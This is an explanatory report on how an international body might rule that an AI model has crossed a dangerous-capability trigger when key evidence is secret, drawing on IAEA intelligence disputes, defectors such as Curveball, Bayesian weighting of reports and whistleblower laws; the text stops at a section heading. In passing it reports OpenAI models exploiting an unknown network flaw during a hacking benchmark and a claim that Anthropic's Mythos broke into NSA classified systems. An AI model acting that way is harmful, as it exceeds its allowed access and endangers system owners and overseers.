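# Classified and hazardous evidence in international findings of AI capability

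## What a capability finding is, and why its evidence may be secret

A capability finding is a formal conclusion by an international body that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that an agreement names as dangerous, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The agreement could attach consequences to a finding, the most severe being a duty to stop training. The agreement's trigger is the capability level at which training must stop, and the finding body is the international body that weighs the evidence and makes the finding.

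The best evidence for a finding may be something nobody is willing to publish. An intelligence service may have intercepted a developer's internal report, or an employee may have spoken in confidence. A test may have produced working instructions for causing harm, and the records that would settle the matter may be a company's trade secrets. The body making the finding would then have to work with closed material, which is evidence shown to the decision-maker but not to the affected party.

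### No trigger is in force

As of late November 2026, no international agreement obliges anyone to stop training a model because of what it can do, and no international body is responsible for deciding whether a model has a given capability. The closest thing to a government proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 original signatories ask UN member states to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but nobody would have to halt anything. Someone would still have to determine that the model had crossed it, and the signatories do not name who that would be. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the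 Call binds nobody, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the Call with Finland's president, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison fits only partly, because inspectors can't weigh or sample a model's capability as they can nuclear material. The UN has an expert panel on AI, whose brief on loss of human control came out alongside the Call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but assessing a class of risks is very different from ruling on one company's model.

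Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts their shares of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 and 15 percent, so about nine tenths of that capacity is in countries that did not originally sign. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a separate channel between the two governments, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Its aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. Either state could use such a line to complain about the other's model, but there would be no threshold or third party to settle the complaint.

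The two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November did not change this. According to the US Treasury secretary, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The Straits Times's *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. President Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

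Other recent texts are further off:

- A UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance in late November by 79 votes to 57, over American and EU objections. It concerns the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes, in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), gives 47 abstentions and cites the UN's own release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), gives 42. The full Assembly was due to take it up in December.
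- The White House Accord, which six American technology companies signed in September, is domestic, and nothing in it legally compels them to do anything, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.
- More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt, as The Decoder explained in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

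Nine of the twelve leading developers have capability thresholds in their internal policies, according to the Korea Times, but they share no benchmark. A finding body would therefore have to work with several definitions of "dangerous" and no agreed way to measure any of them.

### Counting compute and judging capability

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets its training limits without any capability finding. It limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that chips perform while training a model. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. The ceiling is low, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese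 model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A limit on training compute is convenient to enforce. Inspectors can find the chips, monitor them, and estimate the compute used by multiplying the chips' speed by their running time. Developers know the planned size of a training run before they start it, so the limit can prevent a model from being trained at all. Two honest inspectors with the same access should get roughly the same number.

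Compute is only a proxy for the capabilities people fear. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, what takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100), and a developer could then do it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft would therefore restrict research as well as hardware, and let the parties revise the thresholds.

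A capability trigger targets the danger directly, but it requires someone to test the model and interpret the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the main difficulties when one country evaluates another's model. The evaluators must have the right model, since the other country could hand over a weaker one. The process must be secure for both countries. The test must also be effective, which is the hardest requirement because the science of evaluation is so young that evaluators may be unable to measure important properties even after engineers solve the security problems.

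Completing a dangerous task under fair conditions shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. An agreement's wording will also need interpretation. If the trigger is "substantial help" with a weapon, two competent panels could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether it was met.

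Timing is a more serious objection, and Scher and colleagues rely on it heavily. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability, so tests will tend to detect the capability only after some version of the model has it. Governments would then have to control the use of that model as well as further training. This is a good argument against relying on capability triggers alone, but a weaker one against adding a trigger to a compute limit to catch efficient models that are dangerous despite staying under the limit.

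Some proposals would not require a judgment about capability. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group argue for a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. Enforcers would watch factories and supply chains, and would not need to assess what any unapproved model can do.

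Such schemes still involve secret evidence. Scher and colleagues count on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to help find hidden chips and forbidden research. An inspector can visit a building to check an informant's claim that it holds ten thousand chips, but a visit does very little to settle a claim that a model can design a pathogen.

### Four reasons for secrecy

People use "classified" loosely for evidence that is withheld to protect a source, a witness or commercial value, or to prevent misuse. The evidence is kept from different people in each case, so a remedy that works in one case can be useless in another.

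| Reason | Who must not see the evidence | Who might safely see it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a source | The accused state, and anyone who might tell it | Vetted staff of the finding body; close allies | Confirmation by another route; a summary that omits the method of collection |
| Protecting a witness | The witness's employer and home government | The finding body | Anonymity; legal and physical protection |
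| Preventing misuse | Anyone who might copy the method | A few experts, including the accused state's | Publishing the conclusion without the tasks or outputs |
| Protecting commercial value | Rival developers, and states that favour them | Neutral examiners | Inspection on the developer's premises; technical proofs that reveal only the result |

Source protection causes the sharpest conflict. An intercept keeps its value only while the people under surveillance keep using the same line, so the accuser most needs to hide it from the accused party, which has to answer the evidence.

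A witness's name usually needs to be hidden. Their story could in principle be made public, but it may reveal who they are. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict, and only six may have attended a particular meeting. The need for secrecy can end if a witness reaches safety and agrees to speak openly, but it seldom ends that way for technical sources.

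Evidence of misuse is different because its content can be dangerous. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a working method for causing harm. The Decoder relays OpenAI's account of an internal test in which its models, trying to solve a hacking benchmark, exploited a previously unknown flaw in network software. A complete log of that run would be a usable set of instructions until somebody fixed the flaw. Hiding such a log from the accused state achieves little if that state already has the model and can produce the same output, so the purpose of secrecy is to keep the log from everyone else.

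Commercial secrecy reverses the positions, because the accused side holds the evidence and the accuser and the finding body cannot see it. The secret may be the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. No developer will want to hand those to a foreign inspector, however well vetted. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme that includes a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing private data. That could help with weights, but it would not help a frightened employee.

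### Truth, answer and acceptance

Whatever the reason for secrecy, three questions about the evidence need separate answers: whether it is true, whether the accused party can respond to it, and whether other states will accept it.

Evidence can be accurate without being fair to the accused state or convincing to other governments. An intercept can be accurate while the accused state has no chance to explain that the report in it described a plan its developer later dropped. A closed hearing can give the accused state everything it needs to reply but leave other governments with only the finding body's word. Allies may accept a false claim out of loyalty, and rivals may reject a true one. Efforts to get accurate evidence can also make the process less fair. A promise of anonymity, for example, may bring in a truthful witness whom the accused party can then never question properly.

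A single government can act on secret evidence without convincing anyone else, as a claim from 2026 shows. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Outsiders cannot check this, since publishing a full record would expose the weak points of those systems. According to the piece, the administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and its public version. A finding body, however, would have to persuade states that took no part in the test, including some that suspect the tester's motives.

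### State A and State B

Suppose an agreement is in force, and its trigger is a model's ability to guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. State A tells the finding body that a model trained by a company in State B has this ability. State A has an intercepted report from inside the company, a former employee's account, and a test result that it will not publish. State B denies the claim.

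All four reasons for secrecy are present. A wants to keep the interception going, the former employee has relatives in B, and the test transcript contains working laboratory steps. B's company has the weights and training records that could refute the charge, and considers them its most valuable assets. A may have run the test through the company's public service, on a leaked copy of the model or on a stolen one, and may be as reluctant to say which as to release the transcript. B can reply that A tested an altered model, that the employee left with a grudge and that the report was a junior engineer's speculation, and any of these claims could be true.

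The finding body also has to ask how many independent pieces of evidence it has. Three items that point the same way are weaker evidence if they all rest on one person's belief. This could happen if the former employee wrote the intercepted report and A's testers built their test from what the employee told them. To find out, the body would have to learn who the witness is, where the report came from and how A designed the test, which are the details that A most wants to keep secret.

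## Intelligence supplied by states

State A's case against State B begins with an intercepted report. Most accusations under an agreement would probably also begin with intelligence from a state, because international bodies have no spies of their own. According to Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), national intelligence agencies are better at detecting the first signs of hidden activity in arms control, but inspectorates have a legitimacy that agencies lack, so they can visit sites to confirm or disprove an allegation.

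### Finding a project and judging its model

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with the equivalent of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips would be hard to hide because of its size and power draw. They think intelligence services could probably find one with the equivalent of about 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become difficult below 100. Inside a cooperating country, the authorities can also go through sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. Abroad, an agency would have to get the same information secretly.

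Sites in the uncertain range could matter a great deal. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling in their draft treaty. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would take about twelve days.

A satellite image or an electricity bill can support a claim that someone is training a large model, but to learn what the model can do, an agency needs the company's own test results, a person who saw them, or a copy of the model. Even a genuine intercept shows the finding body only what someone inside the company believed or wanted others to believe, and that belief may rest on a badly designed test.

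*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres and the checking of test results as separate tasks. It lists national intelligence among six possible layers of verification and describes it as potentially useful for both tasks. But it also describes intelligence as more adversarial than the other methods, of unclear effectiveness, and harder for third parties, including a finding body, to verify.

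### Permission to use a report

Originator control is the rule that whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. Scher and colleagues note that it can bar a recipient from showing the material even to an oversight body. If part of State A's report came from an ally, State A would need the ally's permission to give that part to the finding body, and the finding body would need permission again to show it to State B.

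Permission may be hard to get even for fairly harmless material. Byman (2025) criticises American release rules because they often default to no foreign sharing, even when the information would not expose highly sensitive sources or methods. He also reports that partners fear the United States will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions. The finding body may therefore receive less intelligence than A could safely give, and may trust what it does receive less than it should.

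The material the body receives will often be an analyst's judgement, which has two parts that are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks the claim is, and confidence is how good the analyst thinks the basis for that estimate is. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that a claim has an even chance of being true. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

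The distinction between probability and confidence affects what a finding body should do next. If A's analysts think B's model has probably crossed the trigger but have low confidence, one more document could change their minds, and a short delay to look for it may be worthwhile. If they have high confidence in a middling probability, waiting for more of the same evidence won't help much.

### The Iran file

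The longest test of an international body's use of intelligence concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly working on them. Until 1991 it mostly verified what governments declared. Then inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from it. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), in *IAEA Verification Activities*, recount the argument that followed. (Both are Russian diplomats, and their article defends Russia's position.)

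Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told its Board in December 1991 that the agency would have been a "paper tiger" if it had relied only on Iraqi officials. He wanted to accept information from national intelligence services, and proposed that two specialists reporting to him should examine it and advise on its use. Western states agreed, but many developing countries objected that he would be legitimising espionage and intruding on sovereignty. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information. It did not settle whether members should hand over intelligence about one another, though the practice grew anyway.

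In 2005 the United States gave the IAEA more than a thousand pages of correspondence, slides, reports and engineering drawings on Iran, which became known as the "alleged studies". They appeared to describe Iranian work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead that could carry a nuclear device. Iran accepted that some details were accurate but said the documents were forgeries. In May 2008 the IAEA told its Board that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Because of this originator control, Iran had to respond to documents it could not examine properly.

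Doubts about the documents' origin have persisted. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, relays in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* a claim by the journalist Gareth Porter that German intelligence got them in 2004 from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an Iranian opposition group with an interest in incriminating the government. Jenkins says there is no proof of fabrication, but he points to factual errors and anomalies that nobody has satisfactorily explained. He also suspects a motive. In autumn 2007 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, was close to clearing the agency's other questions about Iran. This angered four governments that wanted to keep up the pressure, and by early 2008 new information had appeared that seemed to support the documents. The timing is a reason to examine the later material more closely, but it is weak evidence of forgery, since governments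 with a motive to invent evidence may also have a motive to release real evidence.

In November 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, published the agency's case in an annex to his regular report on Iran. The annex covered twelve kinds of activity, from procurement to work on detonators. The agency judged its information "overall, credible" and concluded that Iran had run a structured programme before the end of 2003 and that some work might have continued. Besides the alleged studies, the agency had used material from more than ten states, such as procurement and financial records, and it had questioned the supplier of the documents about its forensic checks and sources. According to Jenkins, the assessment persuaded European Union members to adopt harsh economic sanctions.

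Russia objected strongly. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, explains that its diplomats had begun to call the IAEA's methods "intelligence-driven", a jab at the agency's own phrase "information-driven". They feared that bad information could give the United States cover to interfere in countries where Russia had allies and interests. Iran's ambassador argued that Western states wanted a way into the national security affairs of developing countries. Both governments had interests to protect, but their complaint identified a real gap. Two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, made much the same point in a passage that Jenkins quotes, saying that the agency had no established process for sharing such information with the accused state or the Board.

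In October 2014, Russia's governor at the agency proposed that whenever the secretariat used information its own inspectors had not collected, it should disclose the origin and defend the information's credibility in open discussion at the Board. That would be fairer to the accused, but a state whose source could easily be exposed would stop supplying information. Rauf and Kelley preferred the procedure used by the bodies for the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, where the accusing state puts its case to an executive council and the accused state replies. The accuser has to defend its own claim but can choose how much to reveal. It can also choose to say nothing, which would leave some violations hidden.

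The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, supported part of the original case. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place later. The agency found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills, and it had no credible sign of such work after 2009. The Board closed the item that month.

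The intelligence was broadly right that a project had existed, but determining how far it had got took ten years and produced a carefully limited answer. A finding body would face that harder question with much less time, because a model can be trained, used and replaced several times in ten years.

Amano's best-known defence of the agency's methods came later and concerned different documents. In 2018 Israel's prime minister announced that the country's secret services had taken half a ton of papers from an Iranian archive, then complained at the UN that the agency had not acted on them. Amano replied that October that the IAEA "does not take any information at face value", as quoted by the International Crisis Group. He said it checked all information, including from third parties, against its other evidence and reached its own conclusion.

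In 2020 the agency asked Iran for access to two undeclared sites. Maslov and Ustinov report that Iran would not accept papers based on what it called fabricated intelligence as grounds for a request. The Board backed the agency in its first vote on a safeguards matter in almost ten years, with Russia and China voting against. Inspectors visited both sites later that year, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Even if Iran disputed the archive, it had to explain the particles. Inspectors at a data centre would find no comparable trace of what a model can do.

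### The Niger documents

In 2003 the agency quickly rejected intelligence from the United States, a set of letters that seemed to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. On 7 March, a month after US secretary of state Colin Powell presented American intelligence on Iraq to the UN Security Council, ElBaradei told the council that the letters were not authentic. His staff had compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and outside experts agreed. One letter bore the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. The finding was correct, but it did not restrain the states that had already decided to invade Iraq, and the invasion began within two weeks.

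The Niger letters were easier to test than the Iran papers because the IAEA had the documents to examine and could compare the officials and dates they named with a third country's records. Much of the Iran material described work that only Iran could confirm. An intercept from an AI company might also contain checkable details, such as a model's version number, the date of a training run or an employee's name. But Hibbs notes that states degrade photographs before passing them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. State A might similarly remove the dates and names that would expose a forgery, since those details could also expose its source.

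Even an authentic record of what an informant said can contain false claims, as the United States learned from the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball.

### Why states withhold what they know

Governments often keep quiet about violations they would like to see punished. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) explain this by the risk to the sources and methods behind the intelligence. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, argues that disclosure poses a dilemma only when the benefit of incriminating a violator and the cost of others adapting to what they learn are both substantial. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, for example, Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

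Removing the sensitive parts of an intelligence report only partly solves the problem. According to a 2018 draft of Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, an investigator may need the details that were removed, and without them the audience cannot allow for the accuser's bias. Sharing the full report only with close allies doesn't solve the problem either, because acting on it may require the votes of states that the accuser would never trust with the raw material.

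Carnegie and Carson's solution is an organisation that can keep secrets. It receives the sensitive material, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. It needs secure storage, limits on who may see what, penalties for leaks, and a reputation for technical and unbiased work. Its secrecy need not be perfect, because a state will share once the expected benefit outweighs the remaining risk. One official told them that members of his organisation assumed a few states skilled in cyber espionage could get into some of its systems, but that the protection was still useful because it kept everyone else out.

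Carnegie and Carson tested the argument in several fields. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book, says they gathered data on how 106 international organisations treat sensitive information, and compared organisations before and after reforms that added or removed secrecy. Almost half of the organisations had some process for keeping information confidential. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) combined new data on intelligence given to the IAEA with an analysis of all known proliferation cases. It found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

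The first result is easier to accept than the second. Any count of secret disclosures will miss those that stayed secret. A fall in suspected facilities could mean that states were deterred or that they had become better at hiding them. The agency also gained other powers in the 1990s, including wider access to sites, which makes the effect of secrecy hard to isolate. The review notes that the book does not settle which kinds of confidentiality system work best or what they cost.

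A state that supplies intelligence can still leak it to the press, even if the organisation keeps it secret. In late 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme leaked an Iranian graph to the Associated Press. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably seen it already and was debating whether it was genuine. State A could likewise leak its intercept if it disliked the finding body's slow progress.

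Suppliers can also influence a body by choosing which states to inform on. According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other state does, and this has drawn scrutiny towards Iran and away from allies such as Pakistan. The comparison is imperfect, since Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency's powers there are much narrower. But the draft of Carnegie and Carson's book describes a clear case from 1978, when the United States did not publish strong indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme.

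A state may also have a less self-interested reason to stay silent. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing that more states break it than people thought and by making the violator look more threatening. News that B had passed an AI trigger could persuade other governments to train similar models before anyone stopped them.

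### An information division in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would create an Information Consolidation division to collect intelligence from member states. The treaty would not oblige anyone to spy, or give the organisation its own intelligence service. It would forbid members from interfering with one another's lawful monitoring or deliberately hiding activities from it. The division would analyse the intelligence it received and protect state and commercial secrets. Its analysis could prompt an inspection of a suspected site, and the state concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

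The treaty would require its technical body to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which would make intelligence from states much less useful against the most important suspects. If the United States reported a secret Chinese project, China would get the report, including anything that pointed to the source. Carnegie and Carson's theory and the practice of originator control both suggest that the United States would keep its best evidence to itself. The same would hold for Chinese intelligence about an American company.

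An inspection would also need consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members would be the same two countries. Either could block an inspection of itself unless the rules barred the accused from voting. Scher and colleagues want both powers to be able to check compliance for themselves, and perhaps neither would sign without that assurance. But this arrangement means the division would work best for intelligence about everyone else.

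### How much a report should change the probability

Suppose the finding body starts with a 10 percent probability that B's model has crossed the trigger. It thinks A would produce a report like this one 60 percent of the time if the model had crossed the trigger, and 10 percent of the time if it had not. The second figure allows for honest mistakes, such as reading an engineer's speculation as a test result.

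The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 60/10, or 6. In 1,000 such cases, 100 models would have crossed the trigger and 900 would not. A would report 60 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. Of those 150 reports, 60 would be right, so a report raises the probability that a model has crossed the trigger from 10 to 40 percent.

If there were also a 20 percent chance that A would make the claim whatever the facts were, perhaps to slow a rival, and A otherwise reported as before, it would accuse 68 of the 100 models that had crossed the trigger (20 + 48) and 252 of the 900 that had not (180 + 72). Only 68 of the 320 accusations, or about 21 percent, would be right.

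| Chance that A makes the claim regardless | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the trigger was crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 40% |
| 5% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 21% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14% |

Nobody has measured these figures for AI, and a finding body would have to argue about each one. The arithmetic still shows that checks that expose false reports would help more here than additional surveillance. With an honest A, halving the rate of mistaken reports from 10 to 5 percent would raise the answer from 40 to 57 percent, while improving A's ability to catch real cases from 60 to 80 percent would raise it only to 47 percent.

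A second report of the same quality, from an honest state with its own source, would raise the probability from 40 to 80 percent. If both states had relied on the same informant, the second report would add almost nothing. If each state had an independent 20 percent chance of making the claim regardless of the evidence, their two reports would together raise the probability to about 40 percent, the same as one report from an honest state.

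A state's silence can also be evidence. If A were honest and had looked at B's model but reported nothing, the probability would fall from 10 to about 5 percent. If B were an ally that A would never accuse, A's silence would leave the probability at 10 percent.

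## Testimony from whistleblowers and defectors

State A's second piece of evidence is the account of a former employee of B's company. Unlike an intercepted report, a former employee can answer questions about how the company ran a test, who saw the result and what the managers did next. She may know that the company trained a second, undeclared model, or that it kept only the test runs in which the model failed. She may also know the company's intent, which is hard to establish without someone who was there.

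Scher and Thiergart think a model that a developer uses only internally is harder to judge than one the public can try, and they suggest leaks, whistleblowers and interviews for such cases. Not every insider would help, because someone who worked on the construction of a data centre, for example, may not know what the model inside can do. Baker and colleagues list researchers and engineers among those who could notice that a company had falsified its test results, and builders, suppliers and finance staff among those who could reveal a hidden data centre.

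There are many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the published credits for GPT-4 and 1,254 in those for Google's Gemini. But a company that meant to break an agreement could use a small, loyal team and tell each member little. The number of potential witnesses will also fall as AI systems take over more of the research.

An employee with a grudge may exaggerate, but a grudge is a poor reason to dismiss an account, because contented employees seldom report their employers. A witness who has been promised money or asylum has a reason to say what the listener wants to hear. Most insiders have seen only part of a project and guess at the rest. A sponsoring state can also coach its witness. If A's officers had shown the former employee the intercepted report before she spoke to the finding body, her story would match it for that reason alone.

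### Vladimir Pasechnik

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Soviet research institute, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that was developing biological weapons, some of them genetically engineered, in breach of a 1972 treaty. Western officials had suspected something like this since a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but Pasechnik could tell them what the laboratories were for. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, a former British defence intelligence officer recalls that Soviet compliance caused considerable worry in the 1980s, but that these concerns met with a lot of scepticism.

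Britain and the United States kept his account private. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reconstructs what followed, partly from internal Soviet documents. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the subject when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989. The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Three days later the US secretary of state, James Baker, handed a short paper to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a car with only two interpreters present. On 1 August Shevardnadze answered, "We have no biological weapons." Officials had met twice in late July to draft his reply, and the documents show that he knew about the concealment.

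The British press did not name Pasechnik until January 1993, according to The Spectator (1993). The secrecy did little to protect him from the Soviet government, because Soviet officials knew that he had defected and what he could reveal, and they began preparing for questions within weeks. It did give Gorbachev a chance to end the programme without public humiliation, but the programme outlasted his government.

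Western experts first visited the Soviet sites in January 1991, more than a year after the defection, and left more suspicious. Stronger confirmation came in 1992, when a second insider, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States and supported Pasechnik's account (Saxon 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*). Alibek was in a position to know because, by his own account in *Biohazard*, he was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. The new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, also publicly admitted the programme in 1992.

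That September, a three-country agreement promised unlimited access to non-military sites, including sampling and talks with staff, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). It left military sites to working groups. By April 1994, British and American experts had seen five non-military sites, a minister told UK Parliament (1994).

The two defectors' knowledge was also limited. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions. They learned some of what they knew about military plans from military scientists who let things slip at work or while relaxing. Pasechnik and Alibek could each confirm from experience what the laboratories did, but if they agreed about the generals' intentions, both might have been repeating the same gossip. Similarly, an AI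 engineer could be a reliable witness to a test score but not to how the company's board planned to respond to it.

### Hussein Kamel

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission called UNSCOM began trying to account for the weapons that Iraq was obliged to give up. In July 1995, after inspectors traced large imports of material for growing bacteria, Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's secret weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

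After Kamel defected, but before any inspector had interviewed him, the Iraqi government admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, apparently because it feared what he would say. It blamed Kamel for the concealment and led inspectors to a chicken farm where crates held more than half a million pages of documents. An accused state can't know exactly what a defector will reveal, so it may confess to more than the defector could have proved.

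UNSCOM and the IAEA questioned Kamel in Amman on 22 August. He described how Iraq had deceived inspectors, but also said it had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons on his orders. The inspectors could compare his account of the deception with the crates of documents, import records and other officials' testimony. His claim about the destruction was harder to check because Iraq had destroyed many weapons secretly and kept poor records of doing so.

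The interview notes stayed confidential until early 2003, while officials cited the defection as evidence that Iraq could not be trusted. In August 2002 US vice president Dick Cheney named Kamel among the defectors whose testimony, he said, showed that Iraq was again pursuing nuclear weapons. Kamel could not respond, because he had returned to Iraq in February 1996 and died in an attack on his house within days. American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, so he seems to have been largely right on both points. A finding body that keeps testimony secret would need some way to stop its members from quoting it selectively.

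### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped build laboratories on lorries for making biological weapons. The Germans sent the US Defense Intelligence Agency about a hundred reports based on his interviews, under the code name Curveball, but refused to let American officers question him. Originator control can evidently apply to a person as well as a document. American analysts had to judge his honesty from summaries, without seeing how he reacted when a question exposed an inconsistency.

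His story could still be checked. He had described lorries driving into a building at a point where satellite images showed a wall. A presidential commission later reported that analysts had explained the wall as possible Iraqi deception. Colin Powell used the claim at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. UN inspectors who visited the site a few days later found the wall and no mobile laboratories.

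American officers finally questioned Alwan in March 2004. He could not explain the contradictions, and the CIA withdrew his reports. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam.

Powell had told the council that he had four sources for the mobile laboratories. One was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator in May 2002, after concluding that an exile group had probably coached him. The warning did not reach the people preparing the speech. The major's false account had made Curveball look more reliable because it agreed with his.

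Curveball's claims about a building were easier to test than most claims about an AI model would be. If a former employee says that a model guided a novice through making a pathogen, inspectors could look for the test logs or run the test again, but the company may have deleted the logs and retrained the model. The body making the finding would then depend more on questioning the witness, which the Americans could not do with Curveball.

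### Whom an AI employee may tell

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a model's expert-level help in making biological weapons, so the act would cover the claim against B's company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected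 law-breaking. It may not protect them if a model has crossed a treaty's trigger but the company has broken no domestic law.

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, the attorney general, Congress or their own managers about security lapses or dangers to public safety. Employers could not make them sign away that protection.

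The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the act, and has done so since August 2026. They can report inside the company, to national authorities or to EU bodies, including the Commission's AI Office, which opened a confidential channel in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

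Confidential business material is easier to disclose than classified material. A 2016 US law gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. The EU directive likewise allows a whistleblower to reveal trade secrets when necessary to expose a breach, but it leaves classified information to each member state's rules. In the United States, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an urgent concern involving classified information to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees.

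None of these laws names an international finding body as a recipient of disclosures. An American employee who went directly to such a body could lose her protection against dismissal, and she could go to prison if she disclosed classified material.

### Channels that cross borders

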